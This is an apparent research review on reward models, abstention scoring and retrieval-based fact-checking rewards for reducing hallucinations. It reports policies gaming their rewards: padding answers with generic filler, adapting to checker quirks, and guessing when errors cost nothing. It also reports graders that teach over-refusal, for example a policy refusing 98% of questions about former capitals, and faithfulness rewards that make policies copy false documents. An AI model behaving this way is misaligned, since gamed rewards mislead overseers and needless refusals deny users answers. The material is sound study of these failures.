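Kang and colleagues call an input unfamiliar if answering it requires facts that the pretrained model lacks. To measure this for TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question from Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning it. They counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They counted a multiple-choice question in MMLU as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%.

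Fine-tuning on a familiar example can build on what the model already knows. An unfamiliar example offers little to build on, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what the responses to such examples usually look like. Kang and colleagues propose that it learns one "blind guess" for all of them, and falls back on this guess when it meets an unfamiliar input later:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

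The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example *i*, and L is the loss. P does not depend on the question.

For a reward model that estimates the probability *q* that a claim is true, the blind guess is easy to work out. Suppose a share *b* of the unfamiliar claims in its training data are true. If it gives them all the same probability, its average log loss on them is

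−*b* ln *q* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = *b*. If 80% of those claims were true, the reward model will give a probability of about 80% to any unfamiliar claim, including the claim that the lighthouse is 31 metres tall.

Kang and colleagues trained two versions of a reward model to predict 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both training sets, half of the answers to familiar questions were right. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all right in the first version's training set and all wrong in the second's. Both versions could tell right from wrong answers to familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's scores moved towards 1 for right and wrong answers alike, and the second version's moved towards 0. A reward model can therefore learn a systematic error even when every training label is correct, as it was in both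 sets.

Models that write answers behaved the same way. When the correct option for every unfamiliar training question in MMLU was B or C, the model divided its probability between B and C on new unfamiliar questions. In TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" replies spread at random over the questions, abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. This may help explain why Joren and colleagues had so little success training Mistral 7B to abstain, since they chose which answers to replace based on whether the documents were sufficient, not on what the model knew.

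Unfamiliar examples can also damage knowledge that the model already has, which the blind guess does not explain. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Gekhman and colleagues' earlier finding that hallucinations increase with the share of new knowledge in the training data. These experiments concern models that write answers, so a reward model may not forget in the same way.

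### Two reward models for biographies and plots

Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B to write longer answers, which were biographies of named people and descriptions of the premise of films and books. The reward was 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. To judge the facts, they used FActScore, an automatic fact-checker that splits each answer into single facts and checks them with the help of retrieved documents. FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every answer during reinforcement learning, although later methods do compute rewards from live document checks. They instead used it to label 10,000 examples per task for each reward model, and the reward models scored the policy's answers.

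They compared two reward models trained on answers to the same prompts. The "standard" one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The "conservative" one learned from answers by Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built from.

GPT-3.5 could write many true statements about people who were unfamiliar to Llama. The standard reward model therefore learned from high labels on claims it could not judge, and it gave such claims high scores by default. Llama mostly invented the details when it wrote about unfamiliar people, so the conservative reward model learned mainly from low labels on unfamiliar claims and scored them low by default. Nobody had to identify these claims by hand, because the model that wrote the answers and the model that learned to grade them lacked the same knowledge.

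A reward model that guesses low on unfamiliar claims underestimates the true ones. On average, though, its guesses may be about right, because the policy also starts from Llama and its unfamiliar claims are mostly false too. Kang and colleagues tested both reward models on the policy's answers from before reinforcement learning. The standard model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, and the conservative one did not. A test on GPT-3.5's answers might not have revealed the overestimates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes more generally that a reward model scores only the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning, so its accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading.

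The table gives the share of facts that were true after each kind of training. The scores are calculated by applying the paper's +2 and −3 to those shares.

| Training | Biographies: true facts | Average score per fact | Plots: true facts | Average score per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.75 |
| Standard reward model | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| Conservative reward model | 0.64 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +1.00 |

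Under the paper's scoring, the policy trained with the standard reward model lost points on average for each fact it wrote, so an empty answer would have scored higher. The reward model's overestimates probably hid much of this loss during training, although the penalty for moving away from the starting model also slowed any change.

Both policies wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote far fewer false ones. Its higher share of true facts therefore did not come from writing almost nothing. If the numbers of true facts were exactly equal, the shares in the table would mean about 37% fewer false facts in biographies and 71% fewer in plots.

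In the published examples, the policy trained with the conservative reward model gave fewer details than the supervised model. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, and its one mistake was calling them short films. For *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, with some errors. The policy mentioned only two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

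Unlike the all-true and all-false test, this comparison confounds knowledge with style, because GPT-3.5's answers differ from Llama's in both. The standard reward model may have done badly partly because it had not seen Llama's way of writing. The experiment could have separated the two effects by keeping GPT-3.5's answers but removing the true claims about subjects unknown to Llama.

Another concern is that FActScore both labelled the training data and scored the finished policies. If it tends to accept vague statements, a reward model can learn to reward them, the policy can learn to write them, and the final scores will count them as progress. The conservative reward model could benefit more from this than the standard one, because it was trained on FActScore's labels for text much like the policy's own. Human checks on a sample of the final answers could have shown whether this happened.

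The results also come from one 7-billion-parameter model and two narrow tasks in which the policy can always leave out a detail. Omission would help less when a doctor asks for a dose, because the doctor needs a number. The table gives only one average for each method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

### When guessing pays

The scores of +2 and −3 determine how lenient a reward model must be before invention pays. If it accepts an invented detail with probability *q*, adding the detail changes the expected reward by

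2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 3

which is positive when *q* is above 0.6. A reward model that accepts 80% of unfamiliar claims pays an average of 1 point for each invention, while one that accepts 30% charges 1.5 points.

This formula does not include the chance that the detail is true. A reward model that guesses blindly gives true and false claims the same score, so it can teach a policy whether to include unfamiliar details but not which of them are right.

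Kang and colleagues also trained policies on MMLU and TriviaQA questions, where they could compare each answer with a known correct one. Here *q* is the probability *p* that the answer is right. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so the expected score for answering was 5*p* − 3. In one version abstaining scored 0, so answering was better only when *p* was above 0.6. In the other, abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, so answering was better for any *p* above zero. A random choice among four options scores −1.75 points on average, which is worse than abstaining in the first version but better in the second.

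The policies followed these incentives, with the first version increasingly abstaining on unfamiliar questions and the second increasingly guessing. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to abstain on 40% of TriviaQA questions and 50% of MMLU questions. This gave training some abstentions to reinforce, which it would not have had if the policies never said "I don't know".

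If a right answer earns *r*, a wrong one *w* and an abstention *a*, answering pays when

*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

The formula also applies to the right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Adding 3 to each of Kang and colleagues' scores and then dividing by 5 turns the version that penalises abstention into such a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues propose instead telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error.

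| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, costly abstention | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, free abstention | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Kalai and colleagues, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Kalai and colleagues, *t* = 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to expect a policy to hallucinate on the subjects that a reward model with the same knowledge cannot judge. They turn a pretrained model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, and prove that

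model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the classifier misjudges 30% of statements about birthdays, the model will write a false birthday nearly 60% of the time or more. A fine-tuned reward model may do better than the classifier in the proof, but if it starts from the same pretrained model and sees no documents, it has no other source for the birthdays.

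The way benchmarks are scored can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Judging from the published scores, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. The remedy therefore lowers GPT-5's score if only accuracy counts, but raises it if the benchmark deducts more than about a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

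When the prompt stated the scoring rule, all four frontier models in that study abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Smaller open models hardly respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was right, so the models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this.

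Kang and colleagues' reward built one threshold into their policies, so the policies did not have to be given a rule. Moon cites research in which a single model trained to handle many penalties responded weakly to them, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well at high penalties. Moon also cites a case in which reinforcement learning led a model to abstain on everything, which is a risk of fixing the threshold in training.

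### Which grading errors spread

Kang and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards do more harm than underestimated ones. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found almost the reverse in 814 reinforcement learning runs. The runs trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions without documents or abstain, and some of the graders were judge models. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. Rejecting correct answers had a much wider effect. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy then refused to answer 98% of new questions about them.

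Yue confirmed the cause by changing only those twelve verdicts by hand, which raised the refusal rate for such capitals from 5% to 90%. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates, presumably because the category was so small.

The two results are compatible if how widely a judge's error applies matters more than whether the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers. A judge that accepts one wrong capital city rewards only that answer. The standard reward model accepted unfamiliar claims in general, so it rewarded the habit of inventing them. Similarly, a judge that rejects nearly every answer in a category rewards the habit of refusing to answer.

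A conservative reward model could also teach the policy to leave out true facts it knows. The average number of true facts did not fall across the 5,000 biographies in Kang and colleagues' experiment, but that average could hide losses for a small group of people. Such losses should be rare when the policy and reward model share the same knowledge, because the policy then knows little that the reward model does not. They are more likely for facts that both have half learned. Kang and colleagues concede that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar inputs and that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

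Replacing the reward model with a more knowledgeable grader may help less than expected. Yue took policies trained with either the answer key or a far stronger judge and compared them with an untrained model that sampled 32 answers and abstained when they disagreed. The trained policies were no better at choosing which new questions to answer, and the grader's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions. So for short factual questions, this kind of training mostly changes when a model answers and teaches it few new facts.

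A policy may therefore learn when to abstain without a knowledgeable grader. Yue also rewarded policies for giving the answer that most of their own samples from before training agreed on, without using labels or a judge. These policies earned as much reward as those trained with the answer key, and they kept answering questions about the capitals. But the method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If 30 of 32 samples wrongly give the lighthouse's height as 31 metres, the reward reinforces that answer.

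*Features as Rewards* (2026) also draws the reward from the policy's own knowledge, but uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Small classifiers called probes learn from Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels to grade how well the policy retracts or corrects a hallucinated claim. The probes read the activity of the model from which the policy starts, so they can also run on the trained policy.

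*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives other evidence that a reward model should resemble its policy, but this evidence is less relevant to facts than it appears. The paper reports training one policy with 17 reward models and measuring the results on nine general tasks. Performance dropped considerably when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. In the paper's example of such a mismatch, the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, which builds on the same Llama 3.1 base. The two had probably learned much the same facts in pretraining, so the drop more likely came from differences in their later training than from gaps in knowledge.

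## Reward models for answers that cite documents

A reward model that never learned when the lighthouse was built can still check an answer if it also receives the leaflet. It has to compare two texts, which is easier than recalling an obscure fact. Two early systems used rewards of this kind. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and cited the pages it used, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with quotations. For each system, people compared answers together with their evidence, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The WebGPT paper warned that a policy might learn to pick sources that labellers find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The GopherCite paper pointed out that a claim can be supported by its source and still be false.

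### A test for reward models that see documents

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, built 1,485 pairs of answers to test how well reward models judge answers written from documents. Some pairs test general helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest cover four situations specific to retrieval:

- Multi-hop reasoning: the question needs facts from several documents, and the better answer combines them without a logical error.
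- Citation: the better answer cites the right passage for each sentence, with no missing or superfluous citations.
- Abstention: the documents do not contain the answer, and the better response declines or asks for more information.
- Conflict: the documents include false information that GPT-4o wrote for the test, and the better answer gives the true fact.

Jin and colleagues took questions from 18 datasets, retrieved documents with six search methods and had 24 models write answers. The prompts were too long for people to label efficiently, so four judge models scored the answers. When assessing citations, the judges rated clarity, accuracy and three aspects of the citations on five-point scales. The researchers dropped prompts on which the judges' scores were inconsistent and averaged the remaining scores. They paired answers whose averages differed by one to two points, which kept the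 comparisons from being too easy.

To check the labels, human annotators compared 50 pairs from each of the six groups. Their preferences correlated with the judges' labels at 0.84 on average, and the correlation was lowest for reasoning (0.74) and citation (0.78). If each human label is a binary choice and each side wins about half the time, a correlation of *r* means agreement on (1 + *r*)/2 of the pairs, which would be 92% overall and 87% for reasoning.

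The table shows the accuracy of five of the 45 reward models on the four retrieval groups. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Reasoning | Citation | Abstention | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 77.1% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 83.2% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5% | 62.9% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 69.0% | 76.5% | 67.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 64.4% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
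| Tülu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 56.2% | 63.7% | 53.9% | 42.4% |

Skywork-Critic had the best overall accuracy, at 78.3%, although reward models often exceed 90% on general tests. The models were commonly weak on citations, where accuracy was on average about 10 points lower than for general helpfulness. The implied rewards of policies trained with DPO, such as Tülu 3, did badly when Jin and colleagues used them to compare answers. On the conflict pairs, Tülu 3 scored the misled answer higher more than half the time.

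The four judges were also tested. When asked simply to choose between two answers, GPT-4o matched the panel's labels 69.2% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 64.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini 59.5%. As judges, they had followed detailed guidelines, and averaging had removed some of their individual errors. Some of the apparent inability of these and the other tested models to judge cited answers may therefore come from the lack of such guidelines.

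### Two sets of training pairs

Two later projects trained reward models specifically for this task. For *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues had 15 open models answer search queries from the MS MARCO collection. DeepSeek-V3 then labelled whether each answer was relevant to the question and accurate according to the documents. Each pair contained a preferred answer that passed both checks and a rejected one that failed at least one. For about a tenth of the pairs, the researchers chose questions with a key source missing, so the preferred response was a refusal.

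*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising BBC articles. For each prompt, two of 12 models each wrote an answer. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the two answers for hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, in the question-answering task, attribution to sources. It then picked an overall winner, giving more weight to hallucination and comprehensiveness.

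| | Coman and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 4,000 | 35,000 |
| Labels from | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini |
| Agreement with people | not measured | 81% of 300 pairs |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench | 84.3% on its own test set |
| Best earlier model of the same type | 59.7% | 75.9% |
| Effect on a policy | none trained | people preferred the trained policy's answer in 66% of comparisons |

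The two accuracy figures are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini to label both the training pairs and the test set, so the reward model is marked correct when it repeats mistakes it learned from o3-mini. ContextualJudgeBench is an outside test with 2,000 pairs, based partly on human annotations.

Zhang and colleagues describe their 81% agreement with people as comparable to the 0.84 that Jin and colleagues reported, but the 0.84 is a correlation. By the conversion above, 81% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.62. Zhang and colleagues also report that o3-mini kept 97% of its verdicts when it reviewed them, but it saw its earlier verdict each time, so this shows stability more than accuracy.

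Coman and colleagues found that when the documents did not contain the answer, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored a refusal above an answer in only 8% of pairs. A policy trained with that reward would learn to answer regardless of what the search returned. After training on only about 400 examples of this kind, Coman and colleagues' largest model scored the refusal higher in 81.6% of pairs. It also favoured a real answer over an unnecessary refusal in 92.4% of pairs, so it had not simply learned to reward refusals.

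The same model's overall accuracy fell to 56.9% when it was trained without documents. Coman and colleagues also removed the accuracy check from the labelling rule for this comparison, so the missing documents alone do not explain the fall.

Only Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on a policy. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and fine-tuned the policy on the one that the reward model scored highest. Evaluators then compared 150 answers from the fine-tuned Mistral 7B with its answers from before training. A 66% preference in a sample of that size is very unlikely to be luck. But the evaluators applied the same four criteria as o3-mini, none of which covers whether the documents are true.

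### When the retrieved page is wrong

Both labelling rules favour answers that agree with the documents. Zhang and colleagues explicitly state in theirs that the model should follow the retrieved text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. This is harmless as long as the text is correct.

Suppose a search returns a page that dates a lighthouse to 1847, when the true year is 1874. One answer gives 1847 and cites the page. Another gives 1874 without a citation, because the model learned the year in pretraining.

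| Answer | Faithfulness reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1847, with a citation | 1 | 0 |
| 1874, without support | 0 | 1 |

If six of eight sampled answers repeat the page's false year and two give the true one, GRPO with the faithfulness reward assigns about +0.6 to each false answer and −1.7 to each true one. The correctness reward reverses the signs. Over many such questions, the policy that maximises the faithfulness reward copies the document every time, however often documents are wrong, and learning to recognise a doubtful page would not increase its reward.

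Adding the two rewards together only partly solves the problem. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a faithful one *w* points. Suppose that the document and the policy's memory disagree, that one of them is right, and that the document is right with probability *q*. Copying earns *q* + *w* on average and answering from memory earns 1 − *q*, so copying pays when

*q* > (1 − *w*)/2

With no reward for faithfulness, the policy should copy a document that is more likely to be right than wrong. If the faithfulness weight *w* is 0.5, it should copy any document with more than a 25% chance of being right, and if *w* is 1, it should always copy.

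*Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* shows that training can make a model give a document's answer even when that answer is false. The researchers replaced the right answer in each document with a false one, rewarded the model for giving the false answer and penalised it for giving the true one. On test questions that it could answer correctly without documents, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the planted answer 46% of the time and the true one about 31% before training. After training, it gave the planted answer 95% of the time and the true one less than 1%. The reward was a simple text match, so the result was not caused by errors in a learned reward model.

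The trained model probably still knew the facts but stopped using them when a document was present. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by three points. The habit carried over only partly to a multiple-choice test with false evidence, where two of the three models tested followed the evidence more often after training, but Llama 2 7B Chat followed it less often.

A learned reward model can have the same preference. Coman and colleagues ran their four reward models on Jin and colleagues' benchmark and were surprised to get better results without the documents. On the conflict pairs, removing the documents raised accuracy from 37–48% to 66–72%. Coman and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the benchmark, which they think tests general preferences more than use of the documents, and they give examples of faulty pairs.

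A simpler explanation for the conflict pairs is that the answer the benchmark counts as better contradicts a false document, so a reward model that has learned to reward faithfulness should often choose the other answer. On the reasoning pairs, where faithful answers are usually correct, the documents raised the same four models' accuracy by 5 to 14 points, a larger change than irrelevant documents should have made.

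The harmlessness pairs suggest that the problem extends beyond facts. They test whether a reward model rejects answers that repeat harmful or private material from the documents. Coman and colleagues' models chose the harmless answer in 81–94% of pairs without the documents, but only 48–52% with them. Adding the documents lowered their accuracy by 34 to 42 points, compared with 10 to 27 points for general reward models. A developer who adds a faithfulness reward to alignment training may therefore make the policy less safe when a search returns harmful material.

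### Separate labels for faithful and correct

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to judge separately whether each sentence of an answer agrees with the documents and whether it is true. They used 8,648 answers to queries from a Tencent search engine, split into about 93,000 sentences. One annotator marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents. Another saw that label, used web searches and reference works to check whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason. The reward model learned to produce a faithfulness label, a reason and a correctness label, in that order.

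In one published example, a retrieved document states that China's E-Commerce Law entitles buyers to three to ten times their payment if a seller fails to deliver. When an answer repeated this, the reward model marked the sentence as faithful to the document but incorrect, because the law sets no such ratio. It also accepted an unsupported but correct figure for the calories in ham sausage.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They measured the F1 score for finding wrong sentences and how often the reward model identified the worst of about four answers to a question.

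| Output of the reward model | F1 on wrong sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, then correctness | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, reason, then correctness | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning added | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The faithfulness label alone added very little, and the written reason helped more, but all the gains are small. The test set has 214 questions, so the rise from 34.8% to 36.9% is four or five questions and could be chance. The final model is also a weak detector, with an F1 of 0.345. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.217, since about 12% of the test sentences were wrong. If the model's precision and recall were equal, it would miss about two thirds of the wrong sentences.

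Reinforcement learning improved both measures only when Ma and colleagues gave the reward model extra credit for finding wrong sentences and an extra penalty for missing them. With correctness as the only reward, both measures fell. Nearly 87% of the sentences in the data are correct, so a model can earn most of the ordinary reward by accepting every sentence.

They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-32B, which answered from search results. The policy earned points for correct sentences but not for faithful ones. Because a very short answer can be correct and useless, some versions also used a reward for general preference. GPT-4.1 counted the answers without a single factual error:

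| Reward | 94 difficult search queries | 100 questions from CRUD, a Chinese retrieval benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 48 | 66 |
| Preference only | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

On the difficult queries, the correctness reward alone made almost no difference. On CRUD it raised the number of flawless answers from 66 to 84, but the average share of correct sentences fell from 90.8% to 89.5%. The remaining flawed answers must therefore have had about 66% of their sentences wrong on average, compared with 27% before training. Shorter answers could explain this, since one error is a larger share of a short answer. With both rewards, the average share of correct sentences rose on both sets.

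Ma and colleagues did not train a policy on faithfulness alone, so their experiment can't show how much better their reward is than the faithfulness-only reward it is meant to replace. The method also depends on which facts the reward model has learned. If it never learned the lighthouse's date, it can only make the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe.

### What a reader can check

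There is still a good argument for rewarding faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues include attribution among their criteria partly because it lets users trace information to its source. A reader who sees 1847 with a citation can open the page, notice that it is an old tourist leaflet and look for a better source. If the answer gives 1874 without a citation, the reader cannot tell whether the model remembered the date correctly or invented it. A faithful policy is also easier to repair, because fixing the page corrects every later answer that relies on it, whereas fixing a false memory usually requires more training.

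Opening the source exposes an answer that misquotes its page or cites an irrelevant one. But if the page itself is wrong, as in the Grokipedia case, opening it may only make the reader more confident in the false date. An automatic grader has also already rewarded the false answer during training, and the reader's check doesn't affect the policy unless it feeds back into training.

A policy could also report the disagreement, attributing 1847 to the cited page and 1874 to its own memory, so that the reader knows what to check. A faithfulness reward applied to each sentence would penalise the second date because the page does not support it, while a correctness reward would accept both statements. However, a policy with a poor memory would also dispute pages that are right. A grader without the correct date needs a second source to distinguish a useful warning from a false alarm.

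## Fact-checking against retrieved documents as the training reward

A grader that does not know a fact, such as when the lighthouse was built, can search for a second source. Kang and colleagues found this too slow to do for every answer during reinforcement learning, but in 2025 two research groups made the checks fast enough to use as the reward. They were motivated partly by evidence that reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, hallucinate more than ordinary models.

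### Rewards for the final answer alone

Developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts and reported that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three tests. In one test, HaluEval-QA, a model must choose which of two answers is correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 70.6% of the time, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did so 51.8% of the time.

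Only two of the six reasoning models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four learned by imitating reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. One of these four answered only 11.6% of the HaluEval-QA questions correctly, although random guessing would score about 50%, so it may often have failed to state a usable choice. The published scores also include a counterexample, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

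The evidence from long answers is easier to interpret. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues checked the claims in models' answers to six sets of questions against web search results. On average, the search results supported 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's answers and 44.7% in DeepSeek-R1's. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning counterpart, QwQ 32B, the figures were 51.4% and 38.3%. These pairs probably differ in more than the reward, so the comparison does not prove that the reward caused the difference.

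Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and only correct answers earn a reward. The average training signal is proportional to *p* and its variance to *p*(1 − *p*). As *p* falls, the variance relative to the square of the average, (1 − *p*)/*p*, grows, reaching 99 when *p* is 1%. Li and Ng call the variance itself extremely high when *p* is small, but it is largest when *p* is one half. When *p* is small, most samples contribute nothing to training. With GRPO and eight samples per question, a policy that is right 2% of the time gets all eight wrong in 0.98⁸, or 85%, of groups. All eight rewards are then equal, so no answer becomes more or less likely.

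This better explains why hallucinations can survive training than why training would add new ones. A simpler explanation for an increase is that models have an incentive to guess, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward. Rewarding the final answer also reinforces any false statements in reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to false reasoning steps.

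Their remedy checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. If the passages contradict a sentence in a highly rewarded answer, training makes that sentence less likely. It also makes a supported sentence in a poor answer more likely. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48% to 83%, and the method did better than GRPO trained on the same data with a reward for final answers. But the method needs questions that come with the right passages, and most users' questions don't.

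### A score based on every claim

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead searched for evidence while training the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 questions written by a larger Llama model. After the policy answers a question, the automatic fact-checker VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original VeriScore could take about two minutes per answer, but the researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel.

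If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number with support, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *J*

The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are supported, and the second rewards detail. *J* is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. It is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

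The published comparison shows how the policy behaved without some of these terms. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
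| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded for precision can learn to write very short answers. In these runs, however, it wrote more supported claims than before, and its answers became less relevant. GPT-4o rated the answers from the most precise version lowest. In an early experiment, a policy asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

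The formula explains why such filler is attractive. If a new claim has probability *q* of being supported, adding it raises the expected precision term whenever

*q* > *F*/(*T* + 1)

so the claim only has to be safer than the answer's present score. An answer about the lighthouse with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 10/21, or 0.48. A guess about the lighthouse's first keeper will usually lower that score, but a well-known fact about lighthouses in general will raise it. Five such facts bring it to 15/26, or 0.58, a gain as large as the whole bonus for relevance.

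The bonus still worked in the experiment, raising the win rate above 50%. The paper's main model uses the bonus but not the detail term. That model's precision was 23.1 points higher than the starting model's, but reinforcement learning accounts for only about half of the gain. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 other questions, which alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. DPO after the same fine-tuning reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as reinforcement learning, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

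The researchers used VeriScore both to supply the training reward and to measure final precision, although they used its original version and different models for the final test. They did not have people check the answers, and they concede that the policy may have adapted to quirks of the checker.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4.1 to select prompts that call for facts, and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, BM25 picks eight passages from the saved pages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them and returns the score.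 Because the verifier does not check claims one at a time, the method processes two to four times as many answers in a given time as a reward based on VeriScore.

The paper appears to give two starting points for the hallucination rate in Qwen3-8B's long answers. The 76.2% in its introduction is the rate for biographies alone. The 61.9% in its results section averages biographies with WildHallucinations, a wider set of questions on which the rate was 47.6%. The average is the better summary, although the relative reduction is about two fifths on either measure. The table uses the averages:

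| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average of ten general tests | AlpacaEval (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| Reward from VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
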